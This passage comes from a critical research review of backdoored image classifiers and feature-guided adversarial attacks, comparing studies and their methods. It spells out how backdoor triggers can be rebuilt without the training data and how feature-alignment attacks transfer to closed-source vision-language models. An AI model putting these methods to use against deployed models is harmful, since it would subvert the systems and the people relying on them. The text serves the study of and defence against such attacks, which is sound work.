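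*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports the same pattern under l2 and l-infinity bounds, with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and on larger images from ImageNet.

Abad and colleagues found the opposite. They ran untargeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 models, with 20 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The attack fooled the models on most images, but y_t was among the least common predicted labels. On the WaNet model, only 1.03% of images got that label, compared with the 10% expected if the labels were spread evenly.

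Their explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest class boundary, and for most images the backdoor region is not the nearest. The gradient derived earlier makes this plausible, because it favours whichever wrong class the model already scores highest. A backdoored model has to label clean images correctly, so y_t need not be that class. Targeted PGD with the same budget still reached y_t on 99% of images for WaNet.

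The results of Karayalçin and colleagues fall in between. They tested vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and combine information across the patches at each layer. The models came from BackdoorBench, a public collection, and all had class 0 as the backdoor's target. They attacked 3,200 images per model with untargeted PGD, using five steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images that got the backdoor's label in models trained on data that was 10% poisoned. TrojanNN is a patch trigger computed from a clean model, and SSBA is a faint trigger that differs from image to image.

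| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.6 | 7.6 | – |
| TrojanNN | 17.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Blend | 19.5 | 0.2 | – |
| SSBA | 15.9 | 0.1 | 69.5 |
| WaNet | 37.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| BPP | 20.5 | 41.5 | – |
| Even share | about 10 | about 1 | about 0.5 |

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the pull toward y_t is largely confined to datasets with few classes. The percentages do mostly fall as the number of classes grows, but so does the share y_t would get if images were spread evenly across classes. BadNets drew about twice that even share on CIFAR-10 and nearly eight times on CIFAR-100, so by this measure its pull got stronger, while Blend and SSBA fell below an even share. These multiples are uncertain, because some other classes attracted about as many images as y_t did in the BadNets and WaNet models on CIFAR-100. Class 0 was also always the target,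 so we can't tell from the counts how much of the pull comes from the backdoor and how much from the ordinary popularity of class 0.

Each percentage also comes from a single model, and the percentages vary a lot between models. For BPP on CIFAR-10, the share was 32% with 1% of the training data poisoned, 59% with 5% and 21% with 10%. For SSBA on Tiny ImageNet, it was about 4% with 1% or 5% poisoned and 69.5% with 10%.

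### Why the counts disagree

The three sets of results for WaNet on CIFAR-10 came from these settings:

| Study | Network | Limit on the change | Target classes | Images given y_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | ResNet-18 variant | Set separately for each backdoor | All ten | Over 40% |
| Abad and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | Class 0 | 1.03% |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | Vision transformer | 8/255 | Class 0 | 11% to 38% |

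The first two rows use the same dataset and trigger, so the number of classes and the type of trigger can't explain the gap between them. The architectures are also closely related. The third row shows that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and a target of class 0 don't by themselves prevent a strong pull, at least on a transformer.

A weak backdoor is a better candidate. The trigger worked on 99.5% of images in Mu and colleagues' WaNet model, which had a clean accuracy of 94%, but on 60% in Abad and colleagues' model, which had a clean accuracy of 79%. Abad and colleagues had fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, for at most 20 epochs, without the changes that WaNet's designers made to the training process.

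The transformer results suggest that attacked images are classified as y_t more often when the backdoor is stronger. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the share of attacked images classified as y_t rose from 11% to 35% to 38% as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5% to 10%. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, over the same poisoning rates, the trigger's success rate rose from 39.5% to 78.7% to 85.8%, and the share of attacked images classified as y_t rose from 0.6% to 5.5% to 7.6%.

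But a weak backdoor can't be the whole explanation. Abad and colleagues' BadNets trigger worked on 97% of images, and untargeted PGD on the same model still didn't push images toward y_t in particular.

The attack settings may also matter. Niu and colleagues usually bound the l2 norm, and in the two-path example an l2 attack relied more on the trigger pixels. They report the same pattern under an l-infinity bound, so the norm is probably not decisive, but the size of the change could be. Mu and colleagues chose their attack settings separately for each backdoor, and a setting that suits the backdoor could raise the count. With a larger budget, the attack can also move well past the first boundary it crosses and may end in a different class.

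Class 0 might also have been a rare wrong answer in Abad and colleagues' models, with or without a backdoor. Running the same untargeted attack on their clean models would test that. Running both groups' attacks on both groups' models would be a fuller test, but none of these papers includes one.

### Whether the features match

Mu and colleagues also argue that the attacked images activate the same neurons as the trigger. They measured the l2 distance between the features of attacked and triggered images just before the final layer. For WaNet, the average distance was 15.85 for images attacked on the backdoored model and 48.13 for images attacked on a clean model. For Blend, the distances were 75.09 and 124.22.

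Niu and colleagues instead started from an image attacked on the backdoored model and measured its distance from the triggered image and from an image attacked on the clean model. Across five backdoors on CIFAR-10, the distance from the triggered image was between 0.75 and 0.97, and the distance from the image attacked on the clean model was between 1.60 and 2.64.

Neither comparison controls for the label the model assigns. Triggered images nearly always get the label y_t, and so do many images attacked on the backdoored model, while images attacked on a clean model spread over all the labels. Features this close to the output tend to group images by label, so the shared label alone would bring the attacked and triggered images closer together. In both papers' two-dimensional plots, ordinary images of the target class lie in the same band as the triggered and attacked images. A fairer test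 would check whether the attacked images labelled y_t are closer to triggered images than to ordinary images of that class.

Repairing the models gives better evidence. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on attacked images with their correct labels, then on ordinary images. If the attacked images activate the backdoor, training on them teaches the model to stop associating the backdoor's features with y_t. On Tiny ImageNet, after fine-tuning on ordinary images alone, the BadNets trigger still worked 99.26% of the time and the WaNet trigger 77.45%. Adding the attacked images cut these rates to 1.65% and 5.32%. For Blend, ordinary images were enough, and adding the attacked images made no further difference.

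So the attacked images contained something, missing from ordinary images, that weakened the BadNets and WaNet backdoors. It may have been the backdoors' own features. But training on attacked images also changes how a network responds to small perturbations in general, which could have disrupted the backdoors indirectly.

### What the linear theorem guarantees

Mu and colleagues support their observations with a theorem about linear classifiers. It assumes the trigger adds a fixed pattern P to the image and the attacker poisons ℓ training images. The classifier must separate the clean training images perfectly, with a margin τ large enough that small changes to the weights don't alter any label. Niu and colleagues state the conditions more fully: the model is logistic regression, the training images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than pixel space, and the budget is small enough relative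 to the margin.

Let r be the adversarial perturbation, r_P its component along the trigger, and K the number of classes. The theorem says that

|r_P| / |r| ≥ c / √( c² + (1 + B/A)² )

where c = √2 − 1, A = ℓ|P|² and B = √2 · K / (exp(τ) + K). (This is the published formula with the numerator and denominator divided by A.)

A grows with the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger, and B shrinks as the margin grows. Each of these changes lowers B/A and so raises the guarantee. But when B/A is zero, the guarantee is still only 0.414/√(0.172 + 1), or about 0.38. That corresponds to an angle of 67.5° between the perturbation and the trigger, with 15% of the perturbation's squared length along the trigger. This minimum is too low to establish a close match, although both papers conclude that the perturbation is "very similar to the trigger". The real alignment may be higher.

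The theorem also can't cover the attack most researchers use against the best-known trigger, a small patch. If an l-infinity attack moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε, the cosine between the perturbation and a 3 × 3 patch is at most √(27/3072), or 0.094, because the patch covers only 27 of those values. With even one poisoned image and a patch that turns black pixels white, the theorem would require a cosine of at least 0.36, so its conditions must fail for this attack. They also fail for WaNet, which gave the clearest experimental result, because WaNet doesn't add a fixed pattern.

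### The path through each layer

Karayalçin and colleagues computed the backdoor direction at each layer of the network, not only near the output. This direction is the average change in activations when the trigger is added, and they confirmed its role by removing it from the model's weights. They used the cosine to compare it with the change that PGD caused in each clean image's activations. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. They used only the activations of the classification token, an extra element that collects information from the image patches for the transformer's final layer to use.

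The table shows average cosines for CIFAR-100 models with 5% of the training data poisoned. In each pair, the first number is for images that ended up with the label y_t and the second is for all other images.

| Layer | BadNets | WaNet | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 / 0.00 | −0.20 / −0.21 | 0.11 / 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.05 / −0.28 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.68 / −0.12 | 0.77 / 0.32 |
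| 9 | 0.05 / −0.05 | 0.67 / −0.04 | 0.80 / 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.27 / 0.02 | 0.73 / −0.05 | 0.87 / 0.16 |

For the images that reached y_t, alignment with the backdoor direction rose sharply at layer 6 in WaNet and BPP, well before the output, but only at the end in BadNets. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of that late rise to the label, since an image that the model assigns to y_t must resemble other images with that label by the last layer.

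The BadNets figures might also be low because the classification token missed a backdoor that the attack was using elsewhere. Karayalçin and colleagues found that information about a patch trigger stays in the image patches for most of the network and reaches the token late. Their other experiment makes this explanation less likely. When PGD started from triggered images on the same BadNets model, the average cosine at layer 9 was −0.64 for images that returned to their original label. The token therefore clearly carried the backdoor's signal by that layer, but it carried almost none when the attack started from clean images.

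Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to how visible the triggers are. A budget of 8/255 allows changes about as faint as those WaNet and BPP make, but it can't reproduce an obvious patch. Blend fits this account, since its pattern can exceed that budget and only seven of the 3,200 attacked images on CIFAR-100 reached its target label. SSBA fits less well. Its trigger is also faint, but only one of the nine SSBA models showed both a strong pull toward y_t and a high alignment in the middle layers. In that model, trained on Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, the average cosine reached 0.81 at layer 6. A faint trigger may therefore allow PGD to find the backdoor, but it doesn't ensure it.

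The WaNet results on CIFAR-10 show why we need to measure separately whether an image reaches the target label and how it gets there. With 10% poisoning, 1,203 of the 3,200 images reached y_t, close to the share Mu and colleagues reported. But the average cosine for those images was only between 0.21 and 0.26 at layers 7, 8, 10 and 11, with standard deviations of 0.31 to 0.51. This wide spread suggests that some images followed the backdoor direction closely while many others reached the same label in a different way. Label counts alone would have made this model look like one of the clearest cases of an attack using a backdoor.

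These cosines come from untargeted attacks, so they describe only images for which y_t was the easiest wrong label to reach. On the CIFAR-100 model with WaNet, that was 60 images out of 3,200. A targeted attack has to move the other 3,140 to y_t as well. It might use the backdoor for those too, or it might work another way on images where the backdoor has little effect. Of these studies, only the one by Abad and colleagues measured the alignment of a targeted attack, which served as a baseline for their feature-guided attack.

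### Attacks that start from triggered images

An attacker can also start from an image that already carries the trigger and push it away from y_t. If the backdoor hides the original class without erasing it, the attack should often bring that class back. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this with 15 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, 68% of BadNets images, 60% of WaNet images and 46.5% of BPP images returned to their original label. The rates were lower on datasets with more classes. For WaNet, they were 26% on CIFAR-100 and 16% on Tiny ImageNet. Both are far above what an even spread across the classes would give, but most images still ended up with another wrong label. The TrojanNN figures for CIFAR-100 are unreliable, because the main text gives 35% to 48% and the counts in the supplement give 5% to 11%.

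In the later layers, the attack moved the activations strongly against the backdoor direction. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the average cosine at the last layer in the table was −0.92 for images that returned to their original label and −0.89 for the rest. PGD therefore largely undid the backdoor's internal effect even when the image didn't return to its original label, and it did so without erasing the patch.

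This agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks, which found that PGD needs more steps to change the label of a triggered image than of a clean one. But it doesn't show that an attack from a clean image will activate the backdoor. A triggered image gets its label because of the backdoor, so counteracting the backdoor is a direct way to change that label. From a clean image, the backdoor is only one of many ways to reach y_t. In the BadNets models, PGD reversed the backdoor direction when the trigger was present but barely used that direction when the trigger was absent.

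### Building a new trigger without the old one

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, asked whether someone who had neither the trigger nor the training data could still control a backdoored model. Their method has four steps:

1. Put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and average its predictions over many noisy copies of the image. This makes the classifier more robust, so an attack has to make changes that a person can recognise.
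2. Run an untargeted attack with a large l2 budget of 20 or 60. (Moving every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 12.)
3. Have a person look for suspicious patches of colour in the attacked images.
4. Cut out one of these patches, or make a plain square of its colour, and paste it onto other images as a trigger.

They tested this on six ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes, which they had poisoned in three ways. The best new trigger worked better than the original on all six. On the five-class BadNets model, it worked on 89.2% of test images, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger and 11.0% for patches cropped at random from the attacked images.

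A patch with strong enough colours might fool any classifier, so Sun and colleagues also applied the method to clean models. The resulting patches caused few errors. A user study, which depended less on the researchers' own skill, gave the same result. Fifteen people with a basic knowledge of machine learning examined models from TrojAI, a public set of clean and poisoned classifiers. Five used the full method, and their triggers worked 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones. Another five used attacks on the original classifier, without the added robustness, and their triggers still worked 80% of the time on poisoned models. Ordinary adversarial images therefore contained enough information about these backdoors for non-specialists to exploit them.

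This appears to conflict with the BadNets results on transformers, since Sun and colleagues also studied patch triggers. But their attacks had a much larger budget, and their final patches had no limit on how much a pixel could change, so an attacker could draw something close to the original trigger. The new patches often shared the original's colours, so some may have worked as rough copies. Others looked quite different, including two noisy patches that worked 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the original black-and-white trigger.

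The comparison with clean models shows that poisoning made these classifiers sensitive to patches other than the one in the training data. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the internal activations produced by the old and new triggers, so the new patches could work through the planted backdoor or through a separate weakness that the poisoning also created.

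## What does a feature-guided attack add?

A plain targeted attack may take any route to y_t. A feature-guided attack narrows the choice by adding a term that depends on the network's internal activations:

minimise over δ: CE(f(x + δ), y_t) + β · R(φ(x + δ))

The limits on δ stay the same. R is low when the features φ match what the attacker wants, and β sets how much R counts relative to the label. For example, R might be the distance between φ and the features of another image, or it might fall as φ moves in a chosen direction.

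The extra term changes which successful perturbation the search finds. It can't make y_t reachable from an image where no allowed change reaches it, so a perfect plain search would succeed on every image where a feature-guided search does. In practice, the term may also help or hinder an imperfect search.

Abad and colleagues designed the Feature-Guided Attack (FGA) to steer images toward the backdoor. FGA measures how the original trigger shifts the features, then looks for small perturbations that shift them the same way.

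### Estimating the backdoor direction

The measurement has four steps:

1. Collect validation images that the model labels correctly.
2. Make a copy of each image with the original trigger added.
3. Run both sets through the network as far as its last pooling layer, which gives 512 features per image, and average the features of each set.
4. Subtract the clean average from the triggered average and divide the result by its length.

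Written as a formula, with μ for the averages, the backdoor direction is

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖₂

Every triggered image has a clean partner, so μ_trig − μ_clean is also the average of the individual shifts. Suppose there are two features and two images, and the trigger shifts one image by (4, 3) and the other by (4, −3). The average shift is (4, 0), so d = (1, 0). Averaging cancels the part that differed between the images, and each shift has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with d.

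Shifts of (0.1, 5) and (0.1, −5) would give the same d, even though each has a cosine of only 0.02 with it. Their average has length 0.1, compared with 4 in the other case, but dividing by the length removes this difference. So d describes the trigger's effect well only if the trigger moves most images in roughly the same direction.

### Searching for the same shift

FGA looks for an image x′ that maximises

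J(x′) = −CE(f(x′), y_t) + β⟨φ(x′), d⟩

The inner product ⟨φ(x′), d⟩ measures how far the features extend along d. From a small random perturbation of x, FGA repeats the update

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + α · sign(∇J(x_k)) )

where P is clipping to the allowed intervals, as before. The sign is positive because FGA maximises J. If β = 0, then ∇J = −∇CE and the update becomes x_k − α · sign(∇CE), which is T-PGD. The only difference left is that FGA runs every iteration and returns the last image, whereas the version of T-PGD described earlier stops at the first success.

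Abad and colleagues use 200 steps of size 2/255 with β = 1, and also try β up to 10. They report a budget of 32/255 for their main results, but their appendix lists 8/255 as the default.

The earlier pixel affected the target logit at a rate of 0.5 through ordinary features and −0.3 through backdoor features, so T-PGD raised it. If raising the pixel also moves the features along d at a rate of −0.3, the slope of J is about 0.2 − 0.3β while the model gives the target almost no probability. Once β exceeds about 0.67, FGA lowers the pixel. This strengthens the backdoor's contribution but reduces the target logit overall, so guidance can slow the attack's progress toward the target label.

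The balance between the two terms changes during the attack. Writing w_j for row j of the last layer's weight matrix W, the gradient of J with respect to the features is

Σ_j p_j(w_t − w_j) + βd

The sum is the plain attack's contribution, and it shrinks as the model becomes confident in the target, while βd stays the same size. Sign steps move the pixels by the full step size however small the total gradient becomes, so late in the run the attack follows d almost exclusively, even if β is small. In most of Abad and colleagues' settings, the success rate passed 80% within 50 steps, so FGA probably spends much of a 200-step run pushing images along d after the model has assigned them the target label.

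The inner product depends on the size of the feature shift as well as its direction. Suppose d = (1, 0), and one perturbation shifts the features by (3, 0) while another shifts them by (4, 6). The feature term is higher for the second perturbation (4) than for the first (3), even though the second shift has a cosine of only 0.55 with d, compared with 1 for the first. An attacker who wanted the closest match in direction would use the cosine between the shift and d in the objective instead.

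### Why moving along d raises the target logit

The last layer computes the logits directly from the 512 features, z = Wφ + b, so moving the features a distance s along d changes logit i by s·u_i, where u_i = w_i · d. The target's lead over class j changes by s(u_t − u_j). For example, if u_t were 0.6 and every other u_j were −0.05, a move of 10 would increase the target's lead over every other class by 6.5.

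Abad and colleagues report that u_t is large and positive and the other entries are small. One would expect this after poisoned training, because the model has learned to give triggered images the label y_t, and the last layer can do that only by responding to how their features differ from those of clean images.

A real trigger doesn't move every image exactly along d. If it shifts the features of image x by d_x, the target logit changes by

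w_t · d_x = u_t⟨d, d_x⟩ + ŵ_t · d_x

where ŵ_t is the part of w_t at right angles to d. Abad and colleagues expect the last term to be small because the feature space has many dimensions. Random vectors in such a space are indeed nearly at right angles, but w_t and d_x aren't random. Training shaped both of them, and it rewarded the model for making w_t · d_x large in any way it could. The trigger may therefore owe part of its effect to directions that d leaves out.

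The same calculation explains why other pixel patterns could have the trigger's effect. The network compresses 3,072 colour values into 512 features, and many different pixel changes can produce a similar shift along d. Abad and colleagues call these changes alternative triggers.

### Testing the direction

To check that d captures the trigger's effect, Abad and colleagues moved features directly, without changing any pixels. They took 100 random CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor classified correctly. For each image they measured s, the distance the trigger moves its features, and gave the last layer the features

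φ(x) + a · s · d

for values of a from 0 to 1.5. (The printed formula leaves out s, but the text defines it.) The average probability of the target class was about 7% at a = 0. It rose to about 90% at a = 0.6 and nearly 100% at a = 1, then stayed there. Individual images varied a lot between about 0.3 and 0.7.

This shows that moving along d is enough to produce the target label. Any direction that favours the target would also give the smooth S-shaped rise that Abad and colleagues read as evidence about the backdoor, because the logits change in proportion to a and softmax turns that change into an S-shape. If an image's other logits all moved together, a rise from 7% to 90% over the first 0.6 of the shift would alone imply 99.5% at the full shift.

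The features at a = 1 also differ from the triggered features, although the paper says they are the same. Both are the same distance from the clean features, but the features at a = 1 are shifted exactly along the average direction, d. In the two-image example, the trigger shifts each image's features by 5 but only 4 along d, so the test would move them further along d than the trigger does.

The test also doesn't compare d with any other direction. Moving features in the direction from the average image to the average ordinary photograph of class 0 should also raise the probability of class 0, even in a clean model, so the result doesn't establish that d is specific to the backdoor. The test covers only the BadNets trigger, not the much less reliable WaNet one.

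A defence that uses the same kind of direction in reverse gives stronger evidence than raising the target probability, because it has to restore the correct label and not just remove the target label. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) averaged the feature shifts of 100 image pairs, subtracted this average from the features of triggered images, and ran the rest of the network on the result. They tested seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, at five layers in each network. In more than half of the combinations of backdoor and dataset, accuracy on the repaired images at the best layer came within 1% of the model's accuracy on clean images. The worst result was 84.1% for Input-Aware on traffic signs, compared with 97.5% on clean images.

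The best layer to repair depended on the backdoor. For WaNet it was the third of the five, and repairs at the first two worked poorly. FGA's formula allows any layer, but Abad and colleagues use only the last features before the logits. An earlier layer might separate the backdoor more clearly from ordinary features of the target class, but calculating its effect on the logits would no longer be exact.

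### What FGA requires

FGA needs the model's weights, a set of clean images, the target label and the original trigger. Computing d requires averaging over triggered copies of the images, so FGA cannot find an unknown backdoor. It suits a researcher who planted a backdoor and wants to know whether a defence removed it, or an attacker who planted one and later gets hold of the repaired model.

Abad and colleagues conclude more broadly that a defender doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, only some perturbation that activates the backdoor. A defender could use T-PGD to look for one. But to check by this method that a perturbation reaches y_t by activating the backdoor and not in some other way, the defender would need d, which depends on the trigger.

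Ahlers and colleagues offer a partial solution that requires the defender to have identified some triggered images, but not to know the trigger. They subtract the average features of unrelated clean images from those of the triggered images. They combine this with a second estimate, which compares each triggered image with a blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted copy, assuming that corruption damages the trigger's features more than the object's. Neither estimate needs matched pairs, but both can include differences unrelated to the trigger.

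FGA is also harder to interpret after a defence. Abad and colleagues note that one can recompute d for the repaired model. But if the defence has worked against the original trigger, triggered and clean images may now have almost the same average features. Dividing the small remaining difference by its length still produces a direction of length one, which could reflect a surviving trace of the backdoor or mostly noise. Comparing the length of the difference before and after the defence would help to tell these apart.

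### Matching another image's features

Feature guidance is older than FGA, and researchers have used it for quite different purposes. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, chose a source image and an unrelated guide image, then solved

minimise over δ: ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_guide)‖₂²

with no colour value moving by more than 10 levels out of 255. The objective contains no label. Even so, on 100 random ImageNet pairs, the network gave the attacked image the guide's label 95% of the time and never the source's. The attack used a late layer with 4,096 units and tried to match all of them, whereas FGA steers along one direction and leaves the other 511 free.

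Sabour and colleagues wanted to show that an image can look like one thing to a person while its internal representation resembles that of something else. They compared the features of their attacked images with those from ordinary label-based attacks, because the success rate toward a label doesn't measure internal resemblance. Among units active for either the source or the attacked image in the layer they examined, only 12% were active for both under their feature-guided attack, compared with 39% under label-based attacks. The label-based attacks therefore left more of the source's activity in place.

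They also ran their attack on untrained networks. On the trained network, a budget of 10 levels let the attack reduce the distance to the guide's features in the same late layer to 12% of its starting value. The figure was also 12% on a network with random orthogonal weights, and 26% on one with ordinary random weights. An attacker can therefore move features a long way even in a network that has learned nothing. By the same reasoning, FGA's ability to push features along d is weak evidence of a backdoor unless pushing them along comparable directions is harder.

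### Finding weaknesses that people can describe

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) use "feature" in another sense. They adjust the activations of an image generator, not those of the classifier under attack, to produce a patch with recognisable shapes and colours. They minimise targeted cross-entropy, averaged over many images and patch positions, plus a penalty on fine-grained noise. The patch can cover up to a sixteenth of the image, and its pixels can change by any amount.

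A feature-guided attack is meant to help a person discover what confuses a classifier. Casper and colleagues found coloured circles in patches that made a classifier label bees as flies, which gave them the idea of pasting in a photograph of a traffic light. On one picture, this changed the classifier's answer from a bee, with 55% confidence, to a fly, with 97%. Conventional adversarial patches made from pixel noise are a fair baseline, as are other methods for visualising what a network responds to. The methods should be compared on whether a person can use their results to predict a new mistake. Casper and colleagues describe their evidence as a proof of concept, and they display only the six most successful of 50 images for each pasted object.

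### Reaching models the attacker can't inspect

Most recent work on feature guidance aims to make targeted attacks transfer to unseen models, which plain attacks do badly. In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that only raises the target logit, with a budget of 16/255. It reached the target on 99.6% of images for the network it used, but on only 0.6% to 6.5% for nine others. Their own method, which trains a generator to add patterns characteristic of the target class, reached the target on 98.2% of images for the original network and on 33% to 78% for the others.

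*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a target photograph instead of a target label. The attack takes 300 steps of 1/255, again with a budget of 16/255, to bring an image's features closer to the photograph's in five open models at once. One part of the loss compares a summary of the whole image with a summary of the photograph. Another groups the features of small image regions into ten clusters and matches them with clusters from the photograph, giving less weight to clusters that have no good counterpart. Jia and colleagues also average the gradient over brighter, darker and tinted copies of the image, so that the perturbation depends less on how any one model processes colour.

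They then test the finished images on vision-language models they can't inspect, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and report better results than earlier transfer attacks. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage across 15 models from seven vendors for an attack whose loss emphasizes fine detail in the features.

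The fair baseline for measuring what feature guidance adds is another transfer attack with the same source models, budget and number of steps. Researchers don't always use a fair baseline. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks, retested them under common settings and found that some failed to beat established methods.

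FGA is meant to find perturbations that work through a planted backdoor, so its natural baseline is T-PGD on the same model, with the same budget, starting points and number of steps. Success on unseen models would be the wrong measure, because transfer attacks rely on features that many models share and the backdoor is specific to the poisoned model. Abad and colleagues report that FGA aligned more closely with d than T-PGD did, which is the minimum to expect from an attack that maximises movement along d.

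## What does comparison with the plain attack show?

In Abad and colleagues' experiments, FGA reached the backdoor's label slightly less often than T-PGD. This comparison covers only ResNet-18, because they tabulate T-PGD's success rates for no other network. The table shows the percentage of images classified as y_t, first for the original trigger and then for the two attacks at the stated budgets.

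| Dataset | Backdoor | Trigger | T-PGD, 8/255 | T-PGD, 16/255 | T-PGD, 32/255 | FGA, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 97.30 | 98.18 | 99.73 | 99.89 | 99.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 83.98 | 96.99 | 99.09 | 99.67 | 99.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 60.29 | 99.07 | 99.96 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 88.32 | 22.34 | 64.13 | 93.63 | 92.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 94.79 | 75.19 | 94.27 | 98.37 | 96.32 |
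| CIFAR-100 | Blend | 81.17 | 72.90 | 89.06 | 95.48 | 94.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 53.91 | 83.05 | 96.47 | 99.17 | 98.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | 85.56 | 7.14 | 43.53 | 82.09 | 79.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 99.64 | 34.49 | 73.22 | 93.20 | 89.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blend | 88.00 | 91.50 | 95.74 | 98.08 | 97.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 86.82 | 50.56 | 83.37 | 96.36 | 96.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Input-Aware | 96.42 | 10.70 | 32.52 | 68.80 | 63.44 |

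At 32/255, T-PGD is ahead of FGA in eleven of the twelve rows and tied in the other. The average gap is 1.4 points and the largest is 5.4. Several gaps are under 0.2 points and may be noise.

FGA also seems to have used more computation. The appendix lists 20 steps for T-PGD and 200 for FGA, both of size 2/255. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so T-PGD used about 40 passes per image and FGA about 400. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) identify unequal numbers of passes as a common source of bias in comparisons of attacks. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the same maximum number of passes, and very few outperformed the rest. Such a bias usually favours the new method, which here is FGA. FGA still didn't beat T-PGD, so it would probably do no better in an equal comparison.

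### Why the extra term shouldn't raise the success rate

Write C(δ) for the cross-entropy loss on y_t and A(δ) for how far the features of x + δ extend along the backdoor direction d. A perfect plain attack finds the δ₀ that minimises C. A perfect guided attack finds the δ_β that minimises C − βA. By definition, then,

C(δ₀) ≤ C(δ_β)

C(δ_β) − βA(δ_β) ≤ C(δ₀) − βA(δ₀)

Rearranging the second line and using the first gives

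β[ A(δ_β) − A(δ₀) ] ≥ C(δ_β) − C(δ₀) ≥ 0

The guided attack therefore ends with a loss at least as high as the plain attack's and features at least as far along d. Applying the same argument to two values of β shows that raising β can never reduce A or C. A slightly higher loss usually leaves the label unchanged, which would explain why FGA's success rates are only a little lower.

Guidance could still help because real searches are imperfect. If the gradient of the label loss led T-PGD into a poor local optimum, a push along d might move it out. A clear rise in the success rate under equal conditions would suggest that d leads to a route the plain gradient had missed, but the results at 32/255 show no such rise.

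### Smaller budgets and the Input-Aware backdoor

T-PGD does worse at 8/255, where it exceeds 85% in only four of the twelve rows. Abad and colleagues take its low rates on Tiny ImageNet as a sign that feature guidance becomes more valuable as images get larger. The trend was the opposite at 32/255, where FGA trailed T-PGD by an average of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet.

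Guidance might still help at small budgets. Abad and colleagues say that FGA exceeds 85% in most of their configurations at 8/255, which would put it well ahead of T-PGD, but those configurations include a second network, VGG-19, and a second poisoning rate. They tabulate FGA's rates at 8/255 only for models already fine-tuned to resist the attack, and only 8 of those 24 rates exceed 85%. On ResNet-18, excluding Input-Aware, FGA's rates are all within 6 points of T-PGD's rates on the original models, and FGA is ahead in only one case, by 0.4 points. Fine-tuning may have lowered FGA's rates, so we can't tell from this comparison whether guidance helps.

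Input-Aware resisted both attacks most strongly. Its own trigger worked on 88% of CIFAR-10 images, but T-PGD at 8/255 produced the target label on only 22%. Abad and colleagues suggest that the attacks do poorly because each trigger is specific to one image. But they also class WaNet as sample-specific, and it was the easiest of the four for T-PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Differences in training may matter more. Abad and colleagues trained the Input-Aware trigger generator together with the classifier, and its triggers change the image far more than the other three kinds. A classifier that has seen many strong, noisy patterns during training may have become less sensitive to weak ones. The network matters too. After the fine-tuning just mentioned, FGA at 8/255 made the Input-Aware ResNet-18 classify 10% of CIFAR-10 images as y_t, compared with 76% for the Input-Aware VGG-19.

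The WaNet rows also show that these success rates are a poor measure of the planted backdoor's strength. The WaNet trigger worked on only 60% of CIFAR-10 images, the lowest rate of the four, but both attacks reached y_t on every image at 32/255. So the attacks succeeded on the roughly 40% of images where the trigger failed. They may have pushed the features further along d than the trigger does, or used another weakness.

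### The contrast between 100% and 1.03%

Abad and colleagues cite WaNet on CIFAR-10 as evidence that feature guidance helps. There, FGA reached y_t on 100% of images and untargeted PGD on 1.03%. But the two attacks differ in more than feature guidance. FGA targets y_t with a budget of 32/255 and 200 steps, while untargeted PGD has no target label, a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps.

With the same budget and number of steps as the untargeted attack, T-PGD reached y_t on 99.07% of images. Choosing the target label therefore accounts for 98 of the 99 points, and the larger budget, the extra steps and the feature term together account for the remaining point. T-PGD also reached 100% at 32/255, so none of the increase can be attributed to the feature term.

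### When the baseline stops too early

The number of steps can matter a lot in transfer attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) found that researchers usually ran targeted transfer attacks for 20 steps or fewer. That is enough for untargeted attacks, which converge quickly, but targeted ones need many more.

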